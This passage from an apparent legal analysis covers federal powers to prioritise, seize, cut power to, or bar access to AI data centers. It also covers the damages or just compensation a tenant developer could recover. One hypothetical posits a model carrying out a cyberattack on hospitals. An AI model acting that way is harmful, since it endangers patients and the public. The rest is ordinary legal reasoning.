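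The rest of the Act may soon expire too. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), most of it lapsed in October and November 2025, before Congress extended it to January 30 and then to September 30, 2026. A stopgap bill, published as the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moved the date to December 11. The president signed the stopgap law on September 2, but the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026) mentions extending a broad range of programs and doesn't name the Act. The final law very probably kept the December 11 date, because Jeyaretnam's *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production* (2026) reports that President Trump used the Act in October.

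On December 11, 2026, the president will lose the power to issue new priority orders unless Congress acts again. A House bill would extend the Act to September 2031 but limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April, but the Senate had no companion bill by mid-August. The new limit might not restrict a president much, because dozens of national emergencies are usually in force, but he would have to connect each order to one of them.

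The government can also give orders about a data center's electricity. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary require power companies to generate or deliver electricity in wartime, or when he finds an emergency such as a fuel shortage or a sudden rise in demand. He can act without notice or a hearing, and his authority has no expiry date. In 2025 the Energy Department began using this authority to keep coal plants open past their planned retirement, renewing the orders every 90 days. During a winter storm in January 2026, it authorized the Texas grid operator to call on backup generators at data centers.

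Section 202(c) covers only electricity, so the secretary could not use it to order computing or enter a server hall. But he could order an on-site plant to supply the grid. If a 300-megawatt plant had to send 200 megawatts to the grid, a data center that normally used 290 would have to shut down most of its chips or find power elsewhere. The order has to address the electricity emergency, so it would be hard to defend if its real purpose were to punish one company.

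### Powers to take possession

Section 3816 of the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* comes from the Selective Service Act of 1948, better known for the military draft. It authorizes the government to seize a plant, but only after the owner has refused or failed to fill an order:

1. The president determines that national security requires prompt delivery of "articles or materials". Congress must have authorized their purchase exclusively for the armed forces, or for the Atomic Energy Commission, whose weapons work now belongs to the Department of Energy.
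2. An agency places an order with a company that can produce them, and tells the company that it is using this statute.
3. If the company refuses, delivers late or fails to supply the right goods, the president may take immediate possession of the "plant, mine, or other facility" and have an agency operate it. The government owes a fair rent.

The provision has no expiry date, and the government can use it without a war or a declared emergency. For an order worth more than $25 million, the government must notify the armed services committees and wait 60 days, not counting either house's long breaks. At $3 per chip-hour, $25 million would buy about 46 hours on the 180,000-chip cluster, so a useful order would almost certainly exceed the limit. The statute also lets either house block the order by resolution, but the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that one house cannot veto executive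 action this way. The notice and waiting requirements may still be valid.

The harder problem is that computing is a service, and section 3816 mentions only articles and materials. Title I of the Defense Production Act, by contrast, lists services alongside materials and facilities. An agency could try to avoid this problem by ordering a trained model and calling the file an article. The Federal Circuit rejected a similar reading of a trade statute in *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015), holding that "articles" there meant material things, not digital data. That decision gives an operator a good argument, though it does not settle the meaning of section 3816.

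Section 4882 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code is not subject to the $25 million limit but applies only when the country is at war or war is imminent. The president can then order "necessary products or materials". If the company refuses, he can seize a plant that can manufacture arms or other "necessary supplies", or that the government could readily convert to do so. A court would probably let the president decide when war was imminent. The word "manufacture" fits a data center less well than section 3816's "other facility".

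Communications equipment comes under section 706 of the Communications Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications*. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025), a commentary on the section, describes sweeping powers that the president can use in wartime or a national emergency. A proclaimed national emergency is enough for the president to close radio stations or put them under government control. To do the same to wire networks, he must proclaim a war or threat of war. He can order telecommunications carriers to give defense messages priority only during a war.

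The Act's definition of wire communication includes equipment and services "incidental to" a transmission. That would probably cover the routers and fiber lines that connect a cluster to the outside world. Applying it to thousands of chips training a model would be a stretch, because most of the signals between them are part of a computation. A Lawfare article about whether the president could require vetting of AI models dismisses the Communications Act as a legal basis.

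Closing the network links would still prevent the developer from serving customers from the site or coordinating a training run with other campuses, although a run contained in one building could continue if its data were stored there. The power over wire networks ends no later than six months after the war or threat does, and Congress can end it sooner.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act may also apply, because SB Energy belongs to a Japanese group. Once the president declares an emergency over a threat from abroad, the Act lets him freeze property in which a foreign company has an interest. A freeze could stop SB Energy from collecting rent or transferring its buildings, but it would not give an agency the right to use the computers. The president would also have to connect the freeze to the foreign threat, which would be awkward while Japan is financing the campus's gas plant.

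| Power | Trigger | What the government can do | Main obstacle at a data center | Status on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, Title I | President considers it necessary or appropriate for national defense | Put its orders first; redirect capacity | Operator keeps possession and may be able to refuse orders for computing it never sells | Very probably expires December 11 |
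| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | War or an electricity emergency | Order power companies to generate or deliver electricity | Covers only electricity | No expiry date |
| Selective Service Act, section 3816 | Company fails to fill a military or nuclear order | Take possession and operate | Computing may not be an "article" | No expiry date |
| Title 10, section 4882 | Company refuses an order when war has begun or is imminent | Take possession and manufacture | A data center may not be a manufacturing plant | No expiry date |
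| Communications Act, section 706 | Proclaimed emergency for radio; war or threat of war for wire | Close or control communications equipment | Probably excludes the AI chips | No expiry date |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Declared emergency over a foreign threat | Freeze property with a foreign interest | No right to use what it freezes | No expiry date |

### Seizure without a statute

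In April 1952, during the Korean War and hours before a steel strike was due to begin, President Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's steel mills. Truman relied on his authority as president and commander in chief. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the seizure was unlawful because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him the power to take private property in this way.

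The majority noted that the Selective Service Act and the requisition title of the Defense Production Act allowed the president to take property, but the government admitted that it had not met the conditions of either. The requisition title has since expired, so a president today has fewer statutes to rely on than Truman, who chose not to use them.

Courts now usually apply the test from Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which sorts presidential action into three categories according to what Congress has done. The president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action. Seizing a cluster under section 3816 after the operator refused a valid order would fall into this category. The operator could still argue that the statute does not cover computing, and if it won, the seizure would fall outside the category.

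Jackson wrote of a "zone of twilight" where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, and the result may depend more on events than on legal theory. Suppose officials cut a data center's power for six hours while a model running there was carrying out a cyberattack on hospitals. No seizure statute covers this. A court might accept the short shutdown, but not if it was the start of a six-month occupation.

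The president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress, and Jackson put the steel seizure in that category. Congress had considered and rejected a power to seize plants in labor disputes in 1947. A president who took over a cluster to run government jobs, without first placing an order under section 3816, would probably be in the same position. The government could reply that letting a title expire in 1953 is not the same as forbidding seizures, and that Congress was not thinking about AI. But Congress specified when the government may seize a facility that does not fill government orders, and a president who ignored those conditions would have to explain why they did not matter.

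Federal ownership of the land does not help the president much under this test. The Constitution gives Congress the power to make rules for federal property, and Congress has used that power to authorize leases. For military land, Congress also provided a way to end them. A president who bypassed the lease and seized the building would disregard the leasing statute as well as the limits on seizure.

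### Takeovers in 1917, 1943 and 1944

By December 1917, freight bound for the war in Europe had jammed the railroads leading to the eastern ports. President Wilson took over the national network under a 1916 statute on wartime transport. Treasury Secretary William McAdoo became director general and ran the railroads largely through experienced railroad executives. He pooled cars and tracks that rival companies had kept separate, and the congestion eased. The government kept control for 26 months, until March 1920, and lost roughly $1 billion, partly because it had promised the owners their average earnings from the three years before the takeover.

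The takeover of the coal mines in May 1943 changed much less about how the business ran. The United Mine Workers had gone on strike over pay, and President Roosevelt put Interior Secretary Harold Ickes in charge of the mines. The owners' managers kept running them for the government. Miners returned to work, then walked out twice more in June. The government gave the mines back by mid-October but seized them again on November 1 after a new strike. Ickes settled the dispute that month by agreeing to better pay terms with the union, so the government got its coal largely by giving the miners much of what they had struck for. The Supreme Court ruled on what the government owed one mine owner in *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951).

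In both cases the people who knew how to run the business kept running it. The retailer Montgomery Ward resisted government control. In April 1944, after the company refused to follow a War Labor Board order on its union contract, the government seized its Chicago operations, and soldiers carried the chairman, Sewell Avery, out of his office. The Commerce Department ran the business for about two weeks and left after workers voted to keep the union.

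The dispute continued, so in December the Army seized Ward facilities in seven cities and held them for nearly ten months. The company's management refused to cooperate. The Army controlled only part of the business, and Avery kept the rest, including most of the buying and the company's money. Stores stayed open and goods kept moving, but the Army struggled to deliver the back pay the labor board had ordered, and Avery never accepted the board's terms.

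The case also raised a question similar to the one about computing. The wartime statute covered facilities equipped for "manufacture, production, or mining", and a district judge in Chicago ruled that a retailer did none of these. The Seventh Circuit reversed, reading "production" to include distributing goods, but the Army returned the property before the Supreme Court could decide the case. Government lawyers could cite the Seventh Circuit's decision to argue that an AI data center also produces something, although section 3816 would still require the product to be an article or material.

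An uncooperative AI developer could cause the government more trouble than Avery did. Warehouse clerks could do roughly the same job under an Army officer, and anyone could see what was on the shelves, but a cluster depends on administrators who hold its passwords and could resign. The earlier takeovers also aimed to keep a business doing its usual work, whereas an agency might want to run its own computing jobs on the cluster.

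### Closing the gate of a military base

On a military base, the commander's control of the gates gives the government another source of pressure.

The leading case is *Cafeteria Workers v. McElroy* (1961). Rachel Brawner was a cook at a cafeteria that a private company ran inside the Naval Gun Factory in Washington. In 1956 the security officer withdrew her identification badge, saying she had not met the security requirements. She never learned why and had no hearing. The Supreme Court upheld the decision 5–4, relying on a commander's long-recognized authority over access to a base.

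A commander could use the same authority to bar a data center technician on security grounds, and the technician would probably have no right to a hearing. But the decision does not show that a commander may shut out an entire tenant. Brawner's employer had agreed by contract not to employ anyone at the site who failed the security requirements. The cafeteria stayed open, and her employer offered her a job elsewhere. The Court assumed that the government could not have excluded her for a patently arbitrary or discriminatory reason, such as her religion or political party.

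Leasing land on a military base does not remove it from the commander's authority. In *United States v. Apel* (2014), a protester returned to a designated protest area at Vandenberg Air Force Base after the commander had barred him. The area was on a stretch of public highway for which the government had granted an easement. The Supreme Court held that the trespass statute for military installations still applied, because it does not require the government to have exclusive possession. The same reasoning would probably cover a leased parcel inside the base, so a technician who went to work there after being barred could be prosecuted.

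The company would still have its rights under the lease. Even if the lease did not mention access, a court would probably imply a right to it, because a ground lease for a staffed building would be worth little otherwise. Security rules in the lease might let the commander inspect vehicles, reject particular workers and close the base for a few days during an attack. If he kept out everyone the operator sent for months, he would be evicting the tenant without using the default or revocation clause. The technicians might have to obey him at the gate while their employer sued the government for breaking the lease.

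A short closure could still be effective, because large clusters need constant repairs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 180,000 chips would have about 85 a day. The operator could fix some of these remotely and use spare machines for others, but capacity would fall as broken parts accumulated. A cooling leak could force a shutdown much sooner.

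If the Air Force moves its fences as planned, a data center's staff will still be on military land. The commander could order them to leave, but would need to send people to enforce the order instead of just canceling their badges.

The Department of Energy relies on the Atomic Energy Act to keep people out of its cleanup sites, because the trespass statute in *Apel* covers only military installations. The Act makes unauthorized entry to the department's posted sites a crime. A tenant's employee who enters under a lease has authorization, so the department would first have to withdraw it. *Cafeteria Workers* would help the department somewhat, because the Court also described the government as a proprietor managing its own operations. But much of the opinion rests on the history of military command, and the cleanup sites have site managers rather than base commanders.

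The department has one good reason to close parts of these sites. If demolition released radioactive dust, the department could clear nearby buildings until the danger passed. That would justify keeping a data center's staff out for days or weeks, but not bringing in another operator during that time.

In Ohio, most of the buildings will be on private land, where the department cannot block access. If the department shut OpenAI's staff out of the building on Batch 1, the developer could respond by telling the department to remove its monitoring equipment from the private land.

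## Damages when the government breaks the lease

If the government ends a lease without a valid default, a revocation clause or a statute that allows it to, it has broken a contract. The tenant can sue in the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but will rarely return the site. Courts apply largely the same contract law to the government as to a private landlord, so the tenant can claim damages even if the lease has no term on compensation.

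### Three ways to measure the loss

Expectation damages put the tenant in the position it would have been in if the government had kept its promise. Reliance damages return the tenant to its position before it signed, by covering what it spent because it trusted the promise. Restitution makes the government give back what it received from the tenant. A tenant will normally choose the measure that yields the largest amount it can prove.

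*Hughes Communications Galaxy, Inc. v. United States* (2001) is a leading example of expectation damages. In December 1985, NASA agreed to use its best efforts to launch ten Hughes satellites on space shuttles. The shuttle Challenger exploded the next month, and in August 1986 President Reagan announced that shuttles would stop launching commercial satellites. Hughes had to use more expensive rockets. The trial court found that NASA would have launched only five of the satellites and awarded Hughes $102,680,625 for the extra cost of those five launches. The Federal Circuit affirmed.

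The cost of cover, meaning the extra amount paid for a replacement, is a suitable measure of damages for a company that needs computing power and can find it elsewhere. Suppose a developer pays $400 million a year for a building, has 15 years left on its lease and must pay $520 million a year for a replacement. The extra cost is $1.8 billion, or about $1 billion in present value at a discount rate of 8 percent. The replacement does not have to be identical. Hughes had switched to a more powerful satellite for some of its launches, and the Federal Circuit still accepted those launches as reasonable substitutes. The court also refused to subtract whatever Hughes had recovered by charging its own customers more.

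A well-known award of reliance damages came out of the savings-and-loan crisis of the 1980s. Regulators had persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by promising them favorable accounting treatment, which Congress abolished in 1989. One of the banks, Glendale Federal, first won about $909 million, mostly in restitution, but lost that award on appeal. It later won about $381 million in reliance damages.

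The main case on restitution is *Mobil Oil Exploration & Producing Southeast, Inc. v. United States* (2000). Two oil companies had paid the government $156 million in 1981 for leases off North Carolina. In 1990 Congress barred the Interior Department from approving exploration there for at least 13 months, although the department considered Mobil's plan lawful. The delay lasted at least four years.

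The Supreme Court ordered a refund, rejecting the government's argument that the companies had lost nothing because North Carolina's objections would have stopped them from drilling anyway. It compared the companies to someone who pays for a lottery ticket and never receives it, who can get the money back whether or not the ticket would have won. Justice Stevens, the only dissenter, thought a full refund excessive. Each company received about $78 million, and in *Marathon Oil Co. v. United States* the Federal Circuit refused to deduct anything for the fall in the leases' value.

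Restitution would be worth much less to most data center tenants, who spend far more on their buildings than they pay the government. Suppose a developer prepays $60 million in ground rent for 20 years, spends $6 billion on a building and earns $650 million a year from it after running costs. The government wrongly evicts the developer after five years, and the developer salvages equipment worth $500 million.

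| Measure | Calculation | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | $650 million a year for 15 more years, discounted at 8 percent, minus the equipment saved | About $5.1 billion |
| Reliance | $6.06 billion spent, minus $3.25 billion earned and the equipment saved | About $2.3 billion |
| Restitution | Prepaid rent for the 15 unused years | $45 million |

If the government kept the building, the developer could argue that restitution should include the building's value as well.

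A tenant generally gets no interest for the years before judgment, and Hughes got none. If the developer took six years to win its $2.3 billion, the award would be worth about $1.6 billion at the time of the eviction, discounted at 6 percent a year.

### Proving lost profits

Most of the expectation claim in the table is profit the developer has not yet earned. A contractor cannot recover unearned profit after a termination for convenience, but a tenant can claim it if the government breaches the lease. The tenant has to prove that the breach caused the loss, that the government could have foreseen the loss when the parties signed, and that the amount is reasonably certain.

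Courts do award lost profits against the government. In *SUFI Network Services, Inc. v. United States*, the Court of Federal Claims awarded $118.76 million to a company that provided phone service at Air Force lodging. Nearly $60 million of that was for lost profits. On appeal, the Federal Circuit upheld part of the total award, reversed part and sent the case back.

A new business has more trouble proving lost profits because it has no record of earnings, but it can still recover them. Energy Capital had planned to lend money for energy-saving improvements to low-income housing, but the government canceled the program. The trial court awarded the company $10,082,000 in lost profits. On the government's appeal, *Energy Capital Corp. v. United States*, the Federal Circuit rejected the argument that a new venture can never recover lost profits, but held that the award had to reflect the venture's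 risk.

A similar adjustment could cost an AI company a great deal. In the example, raising the discount rate from 8 to 15 percent cuts the value of the remaining 15 years of income from about $5.6 billion to $3.8 billion.

A site developer with a 20-year sublease can use it to prove much of its lost income, but would still have to show that its tenant was likely to keep paying. A frontier developer's claim for lost income is much more speculative, because the developer would have to predict how good its future models would be, what customers would pay for them and how much of that revenue depended on one building. I think it would usually do better to claim the cost of replacement capacity, as Hughes did.

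### The sovereign acts doctrine

Under the sovereign acts doctrine, the government does not have to pay damages when its own public and general act prevents it from keeping a contract. In the leading case, *Horowitz v. United States* (1925), a man bought silk from the Army's Ordnance Department and received it late, after the price had fallen, because the federal railroad agency had stopped freight shipments of silk. The Supreme Court denied him damages because he should not be better off than if he had bought from a private seller subject to the same embargo.

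For the defense to work, the government needs all of the following to be true:

1. A public and general act stopped it from performing, and the act was not aimed at its own contracts.
2. The parties signed on the basic assumption that such an act would not happen.
3. The government did not accept the risk that it would.

In *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), Glendale and two other savings banks sued over promised accounting treatment that Congress had abolished in 1989. Regulators had seized two of the three after they failed to meet the new capital requirements. The government defended the law as a general reform of banking.

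The banks won 7–2. Justice Souter, who wrote the lead opinion, reasoned that an act is not public and general if it has the substantial effect of releasing the government from its own contracts. Members of Congress had known the law would do this, and some had complained that the government was reneging. The defense also failed on the other two points, because changes in banking rules were foreseeable and the agreements had put the cost of those changes on the government. Only three justices supported all of this reasoning, but the Federal Circuit has since treated it as the core of the doctrine.

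### The unmistakability doctrine

A landlord agency could also argue that it never promised to give up a sovereign power, such as the power to tax or regulate. The argument has three steps:

1. Paying the tenant would in effect block the government from using a sovereign power.
2. A contract gives up a sovereign power only if it does so in unmistakable terms.
3. The lease contains no such terms, so the tenant cannot recover.

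An oil lease that does not mention taxes, for example, does not protect the oil company from a new tax. If the company could claim the tax back as damages, the government would effectively have lost the power to tax it.

In *Winstar*, Justice Souter concluded that the unmistakability doctrine did not apply, because the banks accepted that the new capital rules bound them and sought only damages for the government's broken promise. Justice Scalia and two colleagues thought the doctrine did apply, but found the promise clear enough to satisfy it.

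An evicted data center tenant could make both arguments. It would be asking for money, so the government could keep the land and remain free to regulate AI. It could add that a promise of 20 years' possession is hard to mistake. Souter also listed contracts to dispose of federal property among those that should not need special wording, and a long lease is similar.

The tenant would be much less likely to win if Congress restricted the training of large models everywhere and the building lost its value as a result. In an ordinary lease, the government does not promise that AI law will stay the same.

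The lease's wording on future laws could decide a closer case. The leases in *Mobil Oil* were subject to existing law and to certain future rules under two named statutes. Congress acted through a different statute, so the government could not rely on that wording. The Court noted that the companies would otherwise have paid $156 million for next to nothing. The Army requires its data center tenants to obey future laws, which puts more of the risk on them, but does not mean they have agreed to leave whenever Congress passes a new law.

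### General orders and orders aimed at one developer

It is harder to tell whether an act is general when an official closes a single site. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, the Army shut a construction company out of a compound at Fort Benning, Georgia, for 41 days while Army Rangers prepared to leave for Afghanistan. The Rangers occupied one of the company's unfinished buildings. The company got extra time to finish, but it also wanted $137,744 for the delay and complained that the Army had let other contractors back in.

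The Federal Circuit rejected the claim in *Conner Bros. Construction Company, Inc. v. Geren* (2008) because the commander's order also kept out journalists and ordinary civilians, he had issued it to keep the deployment secret, and the Army gained no economic advantage as a party to the contract. In *The Haskell Company* (2025), the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals applied the same doctrine to a Navy site that closed during the pandemic.

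An agency can still be liable for how it handles a closure. PubKGroup's *Government's Sovereign Acts Defense Lands with a Thud* describes a contractor that the government kept off a missile range during tests. The closures may have been sovereign acts, but the sovereign acts defense failed because the contract required the government to tell the contractor about them. A data center tenant could ask for a similar notice requirement in its lease, since even a few hours' warning would let it save a training run.

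Suppose a cyberattack spreads through AI clusters and the president orders every large data center in the country, on private and federal land, to shut down for ten days. Because the order is public and general, tenants would probably have to bear their own losses. If the energy secretary instead ended one developer's lease because the company had refused to let an agency use its models for surveillance, the government's sovereign acts defense would almost certainly fail.

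A good reason for leaving the contract is not enough to excuse the government from liability. In *Everett Plywood v. United States* (1981), the Forest Service had ended a timber contract because it expected environmental damage, and the Court of Claims rejected the government's sovereign acts defense. The Federal Circuit describes this as a "change of heart" case, meaning one in which the government reconsiders a deal.

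The hardest case would be an order against one developer for a real security reason, such as a foreign intrusion into its cluster. Under *Conner*, an order can affect a single company and still count as general, so the government would have a serious defense to a closure of several weeks. The defense would be weaker if the closure became permanent, or if the agency saved money by using the cluster instead of buying computing elsewhere. In *Conner*, the Army kept its defense even though the Rangers used the unfinished building, but the Army had ordered that building for itself.

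The construction company also lost one of its better arguments by raising it too late. It argued that the Army had accepted the risk of a shutdown by promising that the company's work areas would be vacant. A data center tenant whose lease guarantees access during emergencies should make this argument from the start.

### Clauses that limit compensation

A tenant can prove a breach and still recover little if its lease limits damages. The contract in *Hughes* allowed only direct damages and excluded lost revenue and profits. Hughes recovered its extra launch costs because they were direct, but not the higher cost of its launch insurance, which it had chosen to buy. Under the same clause, a data center developer could probably recover the extra cost of a replacement building but not the income lost from customers who left while it moved.

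Other clauses rule out payment for particular events. When the Army approved a railroad company's use of an ammunition plant in Milan, Tennessee, it required a term stating that the Army would not be liable if a change in the plant's status forced the company out. Such a term would protect an agency that closed or sold a site, but it would be much less useful to an agency that kept the site open and evicted one tenant.

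### Whether a subtenant can claim

The railroad company, Wolf Creek, signed a 25-year agreement in 2018 with American Ordnance, which operated the plant for the Army. The Army later decided to sell the plant and ordered all the tenants to leave by the end of 2021. In *Wolf Creek Railroad LLC v. United States* (2025), the Federal Circuit held that Wolf Creek could not sue the Army for breach because the two had no contract. Wolf Creek may have had no claim against American Ordnance either, because the company had agreed to hold American Ordnance harmless if the government wanted the agreement to end.

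OpenAI would be in a similar position on Batch 1 if its only contract there is with an SB Energy company. The department's approval of the sublease would not be enough, since the Army had also approved Wolf Creek's use of the plant. OpenAI could argue that its landlord signed as the government's agent, but it would have to show that the government clearly consented to this and agreed to be directly liable.

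A subtenant can also argue that the government and the head tenant intended their contract to benefit the subtenant, but this rarely works. Fox Logistics, an unpaid subcontractor at an air base in Afghanistan, relied on an Air Force agreement about how the main contractor would pay its subcontractors. Fox lost because the Air Force had kept its own promises, and the June 2026 decision, attached to Fox Logistics and Construction Co.'s *Application for an Extension of Time to File a Petition* (2026), did not settle whether Fox could enforce the agreement. In another case, PubKGroup reports that the court dismissed a helicopter company's claim even though the government had directed its contractor to drop the company.

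A subtenant's best protection is a non-disturbance agreement signed by the department, because the subtenant can sue if the department breaks it. Without one, OpenAI would have to claim its losses from its landlord, which could try to add them to its own claim against the government. Under *Severin v. United States* (1943), a contractor can recover a subcontractor's loss from the government only if the contractor is liable to the subcontractor for it. If a court applied that rule to leases, a sublease clause shielding the landlord from liability for OpenAI's losses would also shield the government from the landlord's claim for them.

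### Where the money comes from

Before 1956, an agency that lost a lawsuit often had to ask Congress for the money to pay. In 1956, Congress created the Judgment Fund, a standing appropriation for judgments and settlements. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Judgment Fund Fact Sheet* (2026), the Treasury pays from the fund once a judgment or settlement is final, if the claim is for money, was or could have been made in court, and cannot legally be paid from any other source.

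The fund can pay very large claims. It paid $14.2 billion in 2020, including $12.6 billion for breaches of express contracts, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Understanding the Judgment Fund*. The $5.1 billion claim in the example would be a little over a third of that year's total payments.

An agency has to reimburse the Judgment Fund for claims paid under the Contract Disputes Act, which mainly covers procurement. A lease of government land probably falls outside the Act, because the government is not buying anything. The Department of Energy would therefore have to repay the fund if it wrongly ended a compute contract, but probably not if it wrongly ended a ground lease. Its officials would have less budgetary reason to avoid wrongly ending the lease, even though that could cost taxpayers far more.

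The fund also pays settlements, so the government could evict a tenant and settle the claim without asking Congress for new money. Latitude Media reports that seven states are challenging the government's use of the fund for the offshore wind buyouts.

The Antideficiency Act bars open-ended promises to pay, for revocation as well as for step-in rights, so an agency could not agree in the lease to cover all of a tenant's losses. A promise to pay up to $50 million from money the agency already had would be much safer legally, but it would cover only a small part of the cost of a $6 billion building.

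The Act does not prevent a court from awarding damages for breach, because the agency has not promised to pay them. A court could award $5 billion for an unlawful eviction even though no official could have agreed to that sum in the lease. A tenant may therefore be safer with no revocation clause than with one that promises compensation "subject to the availability of funds". If the agency revoked the lease under that clause and had no money to pay the compensation, it could argue that it had not broken the lease, and the tenant might never get a judgment for the fund to pay.

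## Compensation for a taking, and the routes compared

The government can owe a tenant money even if it breaks no promise and a statute authorizes its action. The Fifth Amendment requires it to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. Many of the rules for calculating that compensation come from cases about buildings and businesses that the government took over during the Second World War. Just compensation covers less than contract damages do, so a developer can lose more from a lawful taking than from a breach.

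### What counts as a taking

A lease is property under the Fifth Amendment. In *United States v. General Motors Corp.* (1945), Justice Roberts explained that the amendment protects an owner's rights in a thing, including a tenant's right to occupy a building for a term of years. The government can therefore take a tenant's lease even on land it already owns. Depriving the tenant of the lease is enough for a taking, whether or not the government then uses the building.

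A taking can also occur when the existing managers stay in place. When the government seized the coal mines in 1943, it made mine officials agree to act as its agents, had the American flag flown at every mine and put up signs reading "United States Property". In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), all nine justices agreed that this was a taking and disagreed only about compensation. An agency with lawful authority to seize a cluster would probably owe compensation even if the operator's own staff ran the government's computing jobs.

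If the government ends a lease under the lease's own terms, the tenant usually has no remaining property right for the government to take. *United States v. Petty Motor Co.* (1946) arose when the government took over a building in Salt Lake City and gave the tenants six to 20 days to leave. One tenant, a tool company, had a lease that ended automatically if any public authority took the building. Justice Reed held that the company had contracted away any right to compensation.

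That clause is easy to overlook in a long commercial lease, but in a data center lease from the government, it would let the government take the building and pay the tenant nothing. A trial court relied partly on similar wording in *Yachts America Inc v. United States* (Federal Circuit, 1985) when it found no compensable taking of a lease held by a company that the National Park Service later evicted.

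### Why courts send tenants back to their contracts

When the government evicts its own tenant without a right to do so, the tenant usually has to sue for breach. Courts reason that the government was acting as a party to a contract, and that the contract already provides a remedy. The Court of Federal Claims has quoted *Hughes*, the satellite case, for the rule that takings law has only "limited application" to rights the parties created by contract.

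A refiner stored helium with the Bureau of Land Management, which had promised to deliver gas containing at least 50 percent helium. The refiner alleged that some deliveries contained more than 60 percent methane. In *Keyes Helium Company, LLC v. United States*, Judge Lourie (2025) revived the contract claim but upheld the dismissal of the taking claim over the lost helium, because the refiner received that helium through the contract. In *PGB Hanger, LLC v. USA*, Judge Meyers (2024) applied the same rule to a company whose clothes hangers a federal prison manufacturer had refused to hand over.

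An offshore oil lease is closer to a data center lease than either of these. Two companies had paid $23.2 million for one in the Gulf of Mexico. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion in 2010, the government suspended deepwater drilling and then tightened its safety rules. In *Century Exploration New Orleans, Inc. v. The United States*, Judge Bush (2012) let the companies claim both a breach and a taking in the same suit. She relied partly on a 1934 Supreme Court decision that contracts with the United States are property. Other judges of the same court had ruled the other way.

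The appeals court designated *Keyes* nonprecedential, so a tenant would be wise to bring both a contract claim and a taking claim. The taking claim could matter if the sovereign acts doctrine defeated the contract claim, which is why one of the oil companies wanted to keep its taking claim. The government replied that a breach becomes a taking only if the government also blocks the other party from enforcing the contract in court.

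The developer's rights in its chips and model weights do not come from the lease. If an agency ended the lease and kept the chips to run its own jobs, the developer would have a much stronger taking claim for the chips than for the lease. Accidental damage is less likely to count as a taking. The helium refiner also claimed a taking of its plant, which it said the bad gas had damaged. It lost because it had not alleged that the government took the plant for public use.

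OpenAI may have no contract with the Department of Energy on Batch 1, in which case a taking claim could be its only claim against the government. In *Petty Motor*, the government settled with the building's owner and accepted that it had to pay the tenants separately. If the department condemned the Batch 1 building, OpenAI could likewise claim the value of its sublease, whatever its landlord had agreed with the government. But if the department had validly ended the head lease, OpenAI would have nothing to claim for.

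### Valuing the lease and the buildings

Suppose a developer has 22 years left on a 25-year ground lease. Its buildings and power plant are worth $12 billion, and its chips are worth $28 billion. Moving the chips would cost a quarter of their value, or $7 billion, and put them out of use for six months.

*Petty Motor* supplies the formula for the lease itself:

**Compensation = market value of the remaining term + value of any right to renew − rent the tenant would have paid**

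If the developer pays $12 million a year in ground rent and the land would now rent for $30 million, the lease saves it $18 million a year. Over 22 years, discounted at 8 percent, that saving is worth about $184 million. A developer that pays full market rent saves nothing, so its bare lease has no extra value.

The formula excludes moving costs when the government takes the whole remaining lease. Reed reasoned that the tenants would have had to move anyway when their leases ended. The loss is modest for a company storing office furniture, but here the developer has to pay $7 billion. The formula also excludes lost profits and customer goodwill.

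Compensation accounts for a possible renewal only if the tenant has a legal right to renew. Some of the Salt Lake City tenants had rented month to month for many years, but the Court did not compensate them for the likelihood that they would have stayed. A Department of Energy lease with a ten-year first term and an option for ten more is therefore worth considerably more in a taking than a ten-year lease with only an informal understanding that it will be renewed.

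A more generous rule applies to a tenant's buildings. Almota, a company in Washington State, had run grain elevators on railroad land since 1919 under a series of leases. When the government took the site for a dam project, the current lease had seven and a half years left, and the government offered to pay only for the use of the buildings over that period. In *Almota Farmers Elevator & Warehouse Co. v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court held, in an opinion by Justice Stewart, that the company should get what a willing buyer would have paid for the buildings in place, allowing for the chance that the railroad would renew the lease.

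Four justices dissented, arguing that the majority was in effect paying for a hope of renewal. Justice Powell, who joined the majority, made a point that matters more on federal land: if the government had already owned the railroad for other reasons, it could have put the land to a new use as an ordinary landlord could, and tenants would have borne that risk. The Department of Energy is already the landlord in Ohio. It would argue that nobody should assume it would renew the lease, especially if the lease requires the tenant to demolish everything at the end.

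This argument changes the payment little when 22 years remain on the lease. If the buildings would last 30 years and earn the same amount each year, the last eight years account for about 9 percent of their present value at an 8 percent discount rate. With seven and a half years left, as at Almota, limiting payment to the lease term would remove about half of that value.

A revocation clause is a much bigger threat to the $12 billion because of *United States v. Fuller*, which the Court decided the same year (1973). The Fullers ran cattle in Arizona on 1,280 acres of their own and on 31,461 acres of federal land, for which they had revocable grazing permits. When the government condemned 920 acres of their private land, they wanted the price to include the value that land had from being used together with the federal land. Justice Rehnquist wrote for the Court that the government did not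 have to pay for value it could have removed by revoking a permit on its own land.

He limited the principle. The government must still pay, for example, for the value that land gains from being near a post office the government built. Four justices dissented because the government had not revoked the permits and had no apparent plan to use the pasture for anything else.

*Fuller* could greatly reduce the compensation for a building on land held under a revocable lease. A private buyer who saw a 1 percent chance of revocation each year might pay about $11 billion for the building instead of $12 billion. The government would argue that it owes only the salvage value, because it could have revoked the lease without paying. The developer could answer that a lease creates a property right in the federal land, while the grazing statute expressly denied ranchers one. It could also point out that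 it paid for the buildings itself. The government has the better argument if the clause lets it revoke at any time for any reason. The developer's position is much stronger if the clause applies only during a war and there is no war.

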